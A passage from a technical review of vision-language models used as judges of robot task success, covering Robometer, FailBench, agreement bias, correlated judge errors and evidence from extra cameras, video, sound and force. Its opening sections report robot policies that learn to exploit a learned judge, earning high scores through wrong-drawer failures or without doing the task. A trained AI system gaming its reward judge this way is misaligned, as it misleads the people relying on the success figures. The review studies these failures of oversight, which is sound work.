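Wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled on the real arm after training on Robometer's scores, although the training would look successful from the success rate alone. These failures were 14.2 percentage points more common than after training on the true result (95% confidence interval about 4 to 25 points).

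We can estimate how this changes the judge's miss rate from a related experiment, in which Robometer accepted as complete 89% of wrong-drawer failures, 2% of other failures and 73% of successes. If the same rates applied to the simulated attempts in the table, an unchanged Robometer would miss 17% of failures before training and 32% afterwards. An accuracy figure measured before training can therefore be badly out of date by the end of it.

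More aggressive training can also make the actor worse at the task. In another version of the experiment, 24 fixed patterns of random noise determined the actor's movements, and training could change only how often the actor used each pattern. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 episodes and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

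Other studies have found the same problem with general-purpose models as judges. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random movements and using only a model's scores as the reward. With GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the robots failed mainly because they found ways to earn high scores without doing the task. The researchers' own judge, SOLE-R1, was harder to exploit, but became easier to exploit when trained only on expert videos. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a VLM's reward kept rising on an assembly task that the robot never completed.

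### Why an accurate judge can still mislead training

Robometer passes a normal accuracy test on the drawer task, with an AUC of 85 for telling successes from failures among the actor's attempts before training. But its AUC for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures is only 54, barely better than guessing. The overall AUC is higher because in most failures the robot barely opens any drawer, which makes them easy to score.

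Luo and colleagues use a standard result about reinforcement learning to explain why wrong-drawer failures increase. Suppose training maximises the average reward *r*, minus a penalty of strength β for departing from the original actor's behaviour. The best solution multiplies the probability of each attempt by *e*^(*r*/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. When the penalty is strong, *e*^(*r*/β) is close to 1 + *r*/β. The new frequency of an outcome *c* is then approximately:

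new frequency ≈ old frequency × [1 + (average reward for *c* − average reward overall) / β]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the overall average. On the drawer task, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Wrong-drawer failures therefore increase along with successes, at the expense of attempts that achieve little, even though they score slightly lower than successes.

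The effect also depends on which attempts the actor can substitute for one another. In a second task, a simulated robot had to stack a red cube, with a similar cube beside it. The actor tended to choose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts when the wrong cube was in that position, and eliminated them when the correct cube was there. Luo and colleagues had predicted both results from the actor's attempts before training.

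### Fresh labels and a second judge

The same calculation can be used before training to predict whether training will increase wrong-object failures. A person labels some of the actor's attempts and compares Robometer's average score for wrong-object failures with its average score for the attempts those failures could replace. This check gave the correct prediction in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main experiments, and they made seven of those predictions beforehand. It needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

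If the check finds a problem, the labels can also be used to train a new judge. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 attempts with known outcomes, including some by actors that had already trained on a learned judge's scores. They then trained another version of the drawer actor with either this classifier or Robometer as the judge. The classifier raised success by 15.8 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same, while Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. However, the classifier works for only one task.

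Another remedy requires a simulator but no labels. After each attempt, the researchers returned the other drawers to their original positions, rendered the images again and gave those to Robometer, so actors earned no credit for moving the wrong drawer. On the real arm, actors trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, about as often as those trained on the true result.

A second judge that played no part in training can help only if it doesn't have the same weakness. RoboReward would have been a poor choice here because, on the actor's original attempts, its 8-billion-parameter version gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95 out of 1. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", it still gave slightly higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. RoboReward and Robometer both started from models in Alibaba's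 Qwen3-VL family, which may be why they share this weakness, though the experiment doesn't test that. A position sensor on each drawer would show which one had opened without interpreting the instruction or the image.

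## FailBench: how often separate judges are wrong, and wrong together

Few robots work among drawers fitted with position sensors, so the second judge is usually a VLM that looks at a recording. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliable such judges are by showing thirteen VLM-based judges 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen public sources and asking whether each attempt had succeeded. None of the judges had controlled the robot, so each judged the recording with a fresh context. Because all thirteen judged the same attempts, the results show how often they are wrong together as well as how often each is wrong.

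### Failures that nobody staged

Most earlier tests of failure detection used one robot and one family of tasks, with failures created on purpose, for instance by editing a successful recording or pairing it with the wrong instruction. A judge can do well on such a test by detecting traces of the editing. In FailBench, about three-quarters of the failures happened while a model or a human operator was trying to succeed. Twelve of its sources are recordings of real robots and two are simulations. The benchmark keeps each source's labels, which give 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous.

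Six of the judges are general-purpose VLMs, two are VLMs trained for general robot work, and five are specialists trained to detect robot failures. The judges received video, or 32 still frames if they could not take video. The main score is balanced accuracy, averaged with equal weight over thirteen sources. The fourteenth source contains 30 failures and no successes, so balanced accuracy can't be computed for it.

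Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, scoring 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model also from Google, scored 0.75, and no other judge exceeded 0.69. If all attempts are pooled instead, Gemma leads Gemini 0.76 to 0.74.

The average combines very different scores. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one source and 0.60 on two others, so a developer who tested it on only one robot could have concluded that it was nearly reliable or nearly useless, depending on the robot.

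One of the two sources where the best score in the main run was 0.60 records human operators fitting small parts into an assembly board and removing them. The thirteen judges averaged 0.52 on this source. With only 124 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the best score runs from about 0.51 to 0.69, so even the best judge was barely distinguishable from guessing. In later runs with other settings and cropped images, the best scores were between 0.61 and 0.65.

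Each picture is framed to show the whole workspace, so only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully in its hole. Navasardyan and colleagues looked through the errors and found that the judges usually noticed a robot handling the wrong object but often missed a gripper that had closed on nothing or a grasp that had slipped. They did not count these cases, and they note that judging the assembly board may also require knowledge the judges lack. Four of the sources recorded force or sound, which might show whether the robot succeeded in some of these cases, but the judges received only images.

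### Specialists that score below their starting models

Each of the five specialist judges is a general-purpose VLM that was further trained to detect robot failures. To test whether that training helped, Navasardyan and colleagues ran the original VLMs on the same attempts with the same prompt.

| Balanced accuracy | Specialist | Its starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
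| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five scored lower than the model they started from, although the differences for Guardian and FailSense are too small to matter. The results for Guardian, which is meant to check a robot's plans and individual steps, illustrate the probable reason. It beat its starting model on the two sources its own developers released, by 0.74 to 0.58 and 0.85 to 0.56, but scored lower on the other eleven, 0.60 to 0.64. Its training taught it to recognise the failures in its developers' data, and that did not carry over to other robots.

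RoboFAC-7B scored much higher in its developers' own test, where it was right 80.6% of the time. But 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. FailBench includes 60 attempts from the same source, half of them failures. On these, RoboFAC-7B caught all 30 failures but accepted only 2 of the 30 successes. At the same rates, it would be right 81.1% of the time on the original test, close to the published figure.

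### When in doubt, success

Gemma-4-31B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Navasardyan and colleagues could trace some of its mistakes. When it judged a failed attempt a success, its reasoning had often mentioned the problem. In one case it wrote that a toy might be in a drawer or only at the drawer's mouth, then declared success without settling which. About a failed attempt at stacking, it concluded, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another recording, the gripper drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame, but Gemma described the apple as being in it. The model also failed to reconcile camera views. In one view, some grapes appeared to be between the gripper's fingers, while two others showed them still on the table, and Gemma based its answer on the first.

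In these examples, Gemma's verdict is success unless there is proof of failure, which is a problem for a judge used mainly to catch failures. This evidence is anecdotal, because the researchers read only a small share of one model's errors and followed no fixed procedure.

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, measured the same tendency on a larger scale and called it agreement bias. They asked 14 models to judge about 1,300 attempts by software agents to complete tasks on websites and desktop computers. The models accepted between 80% and 96% of the successes but caught only 34% to 78% of the failures. Most of the judges came from different developers than the agents they judged and still had the bias, so it isn't simply a preference for one's own work, and using a judge with different weights does not remove it. More capable judges had less of it, and GPT-5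 had the least.

FailBench doesn't show whether longer reasoning would reduce a judge's errors. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its verdict was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain its errors. But difficult attempts probably prompt longer reasoning, and Navasardyan and colleagues did not make the model reason for longer about the same attempt.

Andrade and colleagues did. The table shows their results with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

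| | Web: failures caught | Web: successes accepted | Desktop: failures caught | Desktop: successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief written reasoning | 47% | 90% | 63% | 97% |
| Majority of several answers | 48% | 92% | 62% | 97% |
| Extended thinking | 55% | 90% | 73% | 95% |
| Two-step method | 71% | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| Two-step method with extended thinking | 70% | 86% | 86% | 91% |

Extended thinking helped, but the model still accepted almost half of the failures on the web tasks as successes. Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer made almost no difference, because when a model gives the wrong answer most of the time, the majority answer is usually wrong too.

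The two-step method in the last two rows worked better, though it rejects somewhat more successes. The judge first sees only the task and the starting screen, and writes down what a good attempt would involve. It then sees the attempt and judges it against that description. The answer options also matter. FailBench asks for a verdict of either success or failure. When Andrade and colleagues offered only those two answers, without "partial success", the share of failures caught on the web tasks fell from 47% to 36%.

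Andrade and colleagues also tried the method on one simulated robot task, hanging a tool on a stand. The robot succeeded in 24% of attempts on its own, 16% when an ordinary VLM judge decided whether it should change its plan, and 32% when the judge used the two-step method. The percentages are all even numbers, which suggests 50 attempts per condition. If so, the result with each judge differed from the robot's result on its own by four attempts.

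### Measuring how far the errors overlap

FailBench measures overlap by *intersection over union* (IoU). If A is the set of attempts that one judge gets wrong and B the set that another gets wrong, then:

IoU = (number of attempts in both A and B) / (number of attempts in A or B or both)

The IoU ranges from 0, when two judges never err on the same attempt, to 1, when they make exactly the same errors. It averaged 0.28 over all 78 pairs of judges. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the judges mostly fail on different attempts, which sounds encouraging for combining them.

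An IoU of 0.28 is hard to interpret without knowing what to expect from judges whose errors are independent. If two such judges have error rates *a* and *b*, both are wrong on a fraction *ab* of the attempts and at least one is wrong on *a* + *b* − *ab*, so their expected IoU is *ab* / (*a* + *b* − *ab*). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B had pooled error rates of about 0.26 and 0.24, which gives 0.062 / 0.438, or about 0.14. Their measured IoU was 0.27, which means they were both wrong on about 10.6% of attempts, 1.7 times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

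The table gives the same estimate for other pairs. We calculated the last two columns from FailBench's rounded scores, and *r* is the correlation between errors of either kind, not just misses.

| Pair | Measured IoU | IoU if independent | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
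| Qwen3-VL-2B and HY-Embodied-0.5 | 0.68 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The three Qwen models are different sizes of the same design, and their errors overlap more than those of Gemini and Gemma. This fits the earlier finding that language models with a common developer or architecture make similar mistakes. Part of the Qwen models' higher IoU comes from their higher error rates, but their errors are also more correlated.

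The highest overlaps arise more simply, from judges favouring the same answer. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B answer "failure" to almost everything, so both are wrong about nearly all the successes, whether or not they respond to the same things in the recordings. HY-Embodied-0.5 seems to do the opposite, since it caught only 2 of the 30 failures in the source that has no successes. Its errors overlap heavily with those of the smallest Qwen model, which also leans strongly towards "success". A judge of this kind and one like RoboFAC-7B are almost never wrong on the same attempt (IoU between 0.04 and 0.07), but combining them would be pointless, because neither verdict depends much on the recording.

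Wrong labels can also make judges appear to share errors. If a source records a success as a failure, every judge that correctly calls it a success is marked wrong. The eleven judges other than RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B all got the same 59 attempts wrong. Some of those may be mislabelled attempts that the manual inspection didn't reach.

### Which way each judge leans

The judges with nearly constant answers help separate other judges' false alarms from their misses. RoboFAC-7B's errors are almost exactly the set of successes, so another judge's overlap with them shows roughly how many of that judge's errors are false alarms. Overlap with HY-Embodied-0.5's errors shows roughly how many are misses. Gemini's IoU is 0.11 with RoboFAC-7B and 0.33 with HY-Embodied-0.5, while Gemma's is 0.28 and 0.14.

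We estimate from these values that Gemini missed about 36% of failures and rejected about 16% of successes, while Gemma missed about 16% of failures and rejected about 33% of successes. These rough estimates approximately reproduce both models' balanced accuracy. In the source that contained no successes, Gemma caught 73% of failures and Gemini caught 40%.

So Gemma probably mistook successes for failures more often than the reverse over the whole benchmark, even though its reasoning in the examples seemed to show a bias towards success. The examples may explain well why it missed failures, but they don't describe its errors as a whole. The bias towards success is much clearer in Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen models.

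The direction of the lean matters a great deal when choosing a second judge. Suppose a robot's owner uses two judges that each miss 36% of failures, and accepts a task only if both approve. If their misses were independent, 13% of failures would get through. If both judges count doubtful cases as successes and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the joint-miss formula from the start gives 22%. An actor that claims success too readily is a judge with this lean, so a VLM that shares it will tend to approve the claims that most need checking.

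Pairing Gemini with Gemma would avoid much of this. Together they would let through between about 6% of failures (if their misses are independent) and 16% (if Gemini also misses everything that Gemma does). But the pair would also reject between 33% and 44% of successes. That may be acceptable if the robot only has to look again after a rejection, but less so if it has to redo a finished assembly.

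### Three votes, and a little over two opinions

A majority vote limits both false passes and false failures, because no judge can pass or fail an attempt alone. When Navasardyan and colleagues combined the three strongest judges this way, the vote scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best single judge, at about three times the cost. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored 0.55, below the best single judge.

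The gain was so small because the judges' errors overlapped. A vote of three is wrong whenever at least two judges are wrong. If we take Qwen3-VL-8B as the third judge, with an error rate of 0.31, and assume independent errors, the vote would be wrong on about 18% of attempts, and all three judges would be wrong together on about 43 attempts. In fact, all three were wrong on 134. That count and the measured overlap of each pair give an expected error rate of 22% for the vote, which matches its reported accuracy of 0.78. Shared errors therefore raised the vote's error rate by about four percentage points, and no vote among these three judges could get the 134 attempts right.

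Researchers who study judges of text often express this loss as an effective number of judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, their average verdict is as variable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r*, so adding judges soon stops helping. For the three strongest FailBench judges, *r* averages about 0.2, and the formula gives 2.1.

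Text judges do worse. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

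Accurate judges can still share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correlation between these frontier models' errors and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07. But the small models were too inaccurate for their independence to improve the vote. A mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

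Neither study used robots. But if VLMs follow the same pattern, the correlation between Gemini and Gemma may be modest partly because both still make many mistakes, and two more accurate judges could share a larger portion of their mistakes.

### Showing the judge less of the picture

Cropping the images may help the judge when the decisive detail is small. Navasardyan and colleagues gave a model the task description and four frames from the attempt, and asked it to draw a rectangle around the area that would show whether the attempt succeeded. They cropped the images from fixed cameras to that rectangle, left those from moving cameras uncropped, and asked the judge the usual question. With Gemini 3 Flash both choosing the rectangle and judging, the average score rose by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely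 to be due to chance.

The gain was 10.7 points on a simulated source where the object that determines success is small and the workspace is wide, but the score fell by 2 to 4.5 points on three other sources with both successes and failures. On contact-rich assembly, the score rose only from 0.57 to 0.59. With Gemma as the judge, Gemini's rectangles raised the average by 1.9 points but made no difference on that simulated source.

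Cropping adds no information, and enlarging the cropped image to the original size reduced the gain. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, which suggests that the benefit comes from removing distractions. Zooming can help more when the task is to read fine detail. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that this Google model read 93% of instruments such as pressure gauges correctly when it could zoom in and run code to measure the image, up from 86% without those tools. Unlike the reading on a gauge, however, the gap beneath a peg may be hidden from the camera by the peg itself.

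### How newer models do

FailBench appeared in September 2026, but its judges are older than the best models of that time. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 3 Flash from 2025. Google has since released two models with success detection among their main uses. Graesser and Xu found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 outperformed Gemini 3 Flash at success detection in Google's own tests. Its successor judges success from continuous video (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). When asked which fifth of a task a robot had reached, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Neither announcement includes a FailBench score.

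*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) is the closest thing to an update. It tested four frontier models on attempts from two collections that FailBench also uses. One collection contains attempts at tabletop tasks by a low-cost robot arm, the SO-101. The other comes from much more varied laboratories and camera set-ups. The models received four frames from the main camera. The last row gives the best score FailBench reported on its own sample from each collection.

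| Balanced accuracy | SO-101 arm (268 attempts) | Varied laboratories (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Best FailBench judge | 0.78 | 0.83 |

On the SO-101 arm, the newer models look far better, but some of the difference comes from the samples. FailBench took only attempts by the most successful of seven acting models, whose failures may be harder to spot, while Chen included all seven. On the varied laboratories, the newer models did no better than Gemini 3 Flash had done with full video. This doesn't show that they are worse judges, because they saw only four frames, which can easily miss a slip or a recovery. With so few frames, a current frontier model can still be wrong about one attempt in four.

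The 268 attempts include 80 in which the arm had to put a ring on a peg or unclip a cable. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 0.96 on those, so a VLM can sometimes judge whether parts have been fitted together. But a brightly coloured ring on a wooden peg is easy to see, and Chen did not test the small parts on which every FailBench judge scored close to chance.

Some of the remaining error may come from the threshold each model's judgments need to separate success from failure. Chen asked for a probability of success and counted 0.5 or higher as a success. On the varied laboratories, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost equally good at ranking successes above failures, with AUCs of 86.1 and 86.5, yet their balanced accuracies differ by five points. A robot's owner could choose a better threshold for each model by labelling some of the robot's own attempts. However, Andrade and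 colleagues found that adjusting a model's stated confidence did little to reduce agreement bias, and no threshold can separate two attempts that look the same in the frames the judge receives.

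## RoboJev and REFLECT: judging from other cameras, video, sound and touch

A judge may become more accurate because it gets better evidence, such as more frames, another camera or another kind of sensor, or because the model is better. These two causes are often hard to separate because a new judge usually uses different inputs too.

RoboJev-27B, the judge that Chen built and compared with the four frontier models, outputs a probability of success. It receives ten frames from the main camera, evenly spaced from the start of the attempt to the end, plus the last frame from any other camera. The frontier models received only four frames. Chen started from JEV-27B-VL, an open-weight VLM, and trained a small add-on to its language part with 52,598 recorded attempts, leaving the part that processes images unchanged. A verdict takes about a quarter of a second on one data-centre graphics processor.

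### More pictures or more training

Chen also ran JEV-27B-VL without the robot training, once with four frames and once with RoboJev's full input, so we can separate the effect of the input from that of the training. AUC, which Chen calls AUROC, again measures, in per cent, how well a judge ranks successes above failures.

| | SO-101 arm: balanced accuracy | SO-101 arm: AUC | Other laboratories: balanced accuracy | Other laboratories: AUC |
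|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV-27B-VL, four frames | 0.877 | 98.3 | 0.774 | 88.0 |
| JEV-27B-VL, full input | 0.881 | 97.9 | 0.794 | 90.0 |
| RoboJev, full input | 0.952 | 99.3 | 0.782 | 89.0 |

On the SO-101 arm, six more frames and two more cameras made hardly any difference to JEV-27B-VL's performance. Training made a much larger difference, raising balanced accuracy by 7.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 11.5), to 95.2%. But the trained model, RoboJev, was trained on other recordings of the same arm. It ranked attempts from laboratories and robots left out of its training slightly worse than JEV-27B-VL did, though the difference could be due to chance.

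Some of the seven-point gain probably arises because the 0.5 cut-off suits RoboJev better. JEV-27B-VL already ranked nearly every success on the SO-101 above nearly every failure, but its stated probabilities missed the observed success rates by about 11 points on average, compared with 3 for RoboJev. The gain also nearly disappeared on the ring and cable tasks, which the robot training had left out. RoboJev judged 74 of those 80 attempts correctly and JEV-27B-VL 73. GPT-6 Astra, given four frames from a single camera, judged 77 correctly.

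Evidence still matters. When RoboJev received only the final frame, its AUC on the other laboratories fell from 89.0 to 77.6 with the same weights. A few earlier frames seem to make up most of that loss, since going from four frames to ten raised JEV-27B-VL's AUC on those laboratories by only two points.

Some recordings don't show whether the robot succeeded. Chen had a person label 200 videos, each from a different dataset published by robot users, and the person marked 65 as unclear. On the other 135, RoboJev and the four frontier models were each right between 92.6% and 94.1% of the time, so the best and worst differed by two videos. Recording the outcome properly would matter far more to the owners of such robots than choosing among these judges.

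### A second camera

Chen's table can't show what the extra cameras contribute, because the full input adds both frames and views at once, and the recordings from other laboratories include only the main camera's view. The only direct comparison uses two attempts at the ring task that Chen picked as illustrations. With the front camera alone, RoboJev gave the successful attempt a 98.8% chance of success and the failed one 2.6%. Adding the final overhead and wrist pictures changed these to 99.5% and 2.2%.

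Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of a second camera view in *Grounded World Model*, but their system scores actions the robot might take, not tasks it has finished. Before the robot moves, the system generates possible movements, predicts what a camera would record during each one, and measures how closely each prediction matches the instruction. The robot then performs the best match, so a scoring error makes it pick up the wrong object rather than produce a false report.

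In simulation, Li and colleagues tried 14 tasks five times each. With one external camera, the robot succeeded in all 70 trials. With a camera on the opposite side instead, it succeeded in 65. All five failures came from the instruction to pick up "the yellow object", a banana that looked small and distant from that side and lay in the gripper's shadow. When the researchers averaged each movement's scores from the two cameras, the robot again succeeded in all 70. The model and the method for proposing movements were the same throughout, so the second view must have corrected the error.

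Averaging worked because the wrong object led by only 0.002 on the similarity scale in the poor view, while the banana led by 0.105 in the good view. If the wrong object had led by a wide margin, the average could have been wrong too. Averaging also narrowed the lead of some correct choices. For the instruction about fruit, the lead fell from 0.104 with the good camera alone to 0.057. Since the good camera made no mistakes by itself, the experiment can't show that two views beat the better one, but using both does protect someone who doesn't know which camera is better. On a real arm, two camera positions gave 36 and 34 successes in 40 trials each, but Li and colleagues did not combine them.

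The best camera view is hard to predict. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini worked better as reward judges with an external camera alone than with wrist images added, perhaps because the gripper fills or blocks much of the wrist camera's view. Also showing them the start of the attempt didn't help. But in *ROVER* (2025), which tested how well VLMs estimate a robot's progress from video, every method did best with the wrist camera and worse with a camera to the left or right of the robot.

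*MVR* (2026), which uses a VLM's video scores to help train robots, may explain part of the disagreement. Adding a wrist camera left average success over ten simulated tasks about the same (51% with it, 54% without), but it helped with tasks such as unplugging a peg and slightly hurt tasks that mainly needed large arm movements. A wrist camera may therefore be worth having when the result depends on what happens at the fingers. This evidence is indirect because *MVR* and Schroeder and colleagues measured how well robots learned from the scores, not how often the verdicts were right.

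### Video instead of snapshots

Even ten frames can miss a brief event. If a robot takes 30 seconds to carry a glass of water to a table, ten evenly spaced frames are more than three seconds apart, and a splash may fall between two of them. According to Hansen and Xu, Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, detects success from raw video instead of snapshots so that it can catch spills, slips and misalignments while the robot is still working.

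They report that the model was right 57.4% of the time on the progress test. On the related task of finding the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was 91.3% accurate, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. An error of a second could overfill a cup, but it would matter little to someone checking afterwards whether the robot had finished.

Google's developer guide *Video understanding* shows how to use moment finding to judge success. Its sample prompt has the model return the second at which the task was successfully completed, or an empty answer if it never was. This is more useful than a plain yes because a person or a second judge can go straight to that second of the video. But the miss rate depends on how often the model gives a time for a video of a failed attempt, and neither Google page reports that number. The progress brackets are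 less suitable for checking completion because the highest one runs from 80% to 100%, so it could include both a robot that has finished and one that is still holding the cup just above the shelf.

Neither page compares the same model on video and on snapshots. ER 2 has both a new model and a new input, so its improvement over ER 1.6 can't be credited to video alone. Video can also leave the outcome unclear at any frame rate. One of Google's examples of a task to verify is tightening a light bulb. A video can show that the bulb has stopped turning, but not whether it stopped because it is tight or because the thread has jammed.

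### A sound in the summary

Sound can reveal failures that the camera can't see, such as a cup falling behind the gripper. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) was early in adding sound to the text log that a language model uses to explain a robot's failure. Its software drops the quiet parts of the audio and matches each remaining sound to the closest description in a fixed list, such as "something drops" or "water runs in sink". It adds that description to the time-stamped log, along with the robot's current action and the objects its camera detected. GPT-4 then reads the log, checks the robot's subgoals one by one, and explains what went wrong.

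In one simulated task, the robot has to boil water. It drops the full pot on the way to the stove at 0:36 and tries to put it on the burner at 0:44. A check at the end of that step shows only that the gripper is empty. The log also records that something dropped at 0:36, which gives the cause and time of the failure.

Liu and colleagues tested the value of sound on 30 failures in a toy kitchen, where a person steered a real arm to imitate a robot's mistakes. Judging from the percentages, 16 were execution failures and 14 were planning failures. For the execution failures, human raters accepted 11 explanations when the log included sound and 8 when it did not. The system placed the failure at the right time in 15 cases with sound and 11 without. Sound made no difference to the planning failures, 11 of which the system explained correctly either way, which makes sense because a robot that correctly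 carries out a bad plan still makes the expected sounds.

These figures measure how well the method explains failures, not whether it can tell failure from success. All 30 recordings showed failed tasks, and the method assumes the task failed. If every subgoal looks complete, it searches for a mistake in the plan. We can't tell how often a harmless noise would make it judge a successful task a failure. GPT-4 also receives only the description, so if the software mistakes the sound of a closing drawer for a falling pot, GPT-4 reads that the pot fell. A towel that slips to the floor may be too quiet to appear in the log.

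### Force and touch in the verdict

*REASSEMBLE* (Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues, 2025) seems well suited to measuring how much sound and touch add to a judge's verdict. The dataset contains 4,551 actions in which people steered a robot arm to fit parts into a standard assembly board or take them out, and 516 of these failed. Every FailBench judge scored close to chance on this kind of work. The recordings include video from three ordinary cameras, sound from three microphones and readings from a force sensor in the robot's wrist. When the robot inserts a waterproof connector, for instance, the force drops briefly as the plug lines up, then rises as the gripper pushes until the plug snaps in. The people steering could feel such forces through their controller, which helped them tell whether a part had gone in, but a judge that only watches the video lacks this information.

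But the researchers trained their own success detector on the wrist camera alone. It was right 96% of the time about whether an action was ready to start, had worked or had gone wrong. So a detector trained on one particular board can judge well from camera images, although the 96% combines failures with the far more common successes. There was no version that used force or sound to compare it with. Navasardyan and colleagues propose the same comparison as a next step for FailBench, to find out how much of the remaining difficulty comes from the images.

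*Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues, 2025) compares the senses on a robot that screws caps onto chemistry vials. A badly fitted cap could expose someone to a toxic chemical, so the robot checks each step before going on. It has a camera on the gripper, a wrist sensor that measures pushes and twists, and touch sensors in its fingertips. The researchers trained a separate small model for each sense, then tested each model in 50 trials on the robot, alternating good and bad outcomes.

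| Correct verdicts | Camera | Force | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cap seated properly on the vial? | 88% | 96% | 82% |
| Is the cap fully tightened? | not used | 94% | 76% |

For tightening, the researchers left the camera out because even people couldn't tell from its pictures whether a cap was tight, so a better vision model would not have helped. The first row is harder to interpret because each sense had its own kind of model, so the differences could come from the sensor, the model or both. The camera's model had scored 98.8% on stored test images but was less accurate on the robot, mainly because a cap that is nearly in place looks very similar to one that is fully in place.

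On tightening, the touch sensor tended to make the more dangerous mistake of passing caps that were not properly fastened, for example because the threads had crossed or were dirty. It was wrong in 12 of 50 trials, so if all 12 errors were of this kind, it passed almost half of the 25 bad caps.

The robot combines the senses in a weighted vote. In another 50 trials with good and bad caps, the seating check succeeded 94% of the time, presumably meaning that its verdict was correct. Force alone had scored 96%. The other two senses had little to add because they were much less accurate than force. Even if three senses with the accuracies in the first row made completely independent errors, a simple majority vote would be right 96.8% of the time, less than one point better than force alone.

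A vote is also a poor way to combine two senses, as in the tightening check, because the sense with more weight decides the result whenever they disagree. Requiring both to indicate success would be safer here, and a false alarm would only make the robot give the cap another quarter turn.

Some of this evidence is available without a new sensor. *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies* (2025) used about 500 insertions to train detectors for the moment when two plastic parts snap together. A detector that used the effort in the arm's joints reached an F1 of 0.86, and one that used a dedicated force sensor reached 0.87. But an actor often receives its joint readings too, so a wrong reading can lead the actor and its verifier to make the same mistake, as could have happened with the early-closing gripper in *ReViP*.

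Force readings can also be ambiguous. *CoTacWAM* (2026), a system that plans a robot's movements from vision and touch, has to recognise failed insertions. A plug can meet strong resistance whether it slides into its socket or hits the panel beside it, so a peak in the force doesn't show which has happened. The system's failure detector therefore uses the recent history of forces and of joint and gripper movements, and reports a failure only if its score stays high for some time. When the force rises, the plug is probably going in if it is still advancing, but probably isn't if it has stopped short. For the same reason, a judge that gets one force reading at the end of an attempt may do no better than one that gets a single picture.

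### When touch helps the actor

Most experiments with touch measure how well a robot performs a task, not how well anything judges the result. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra five simulated tasks that depend on contact, such as plugging in an HDMI cable, and ran 100 trials with each kind of input.

| Input | Tasks completed |
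|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
| Touch alone | 16% |
| Camera images and touch-sensor images | 30% |
| Camera images and forces written as text | 50% |
| Camera images, touch-sensor images and forces as text | 48% |

These are success rates, and the set-up could not have tested how well the model judges the final result. Before finishing, the agent calls a tool that reports whether the simulator counts the task as complete, so a false belief about the result would not have ended the attempt.

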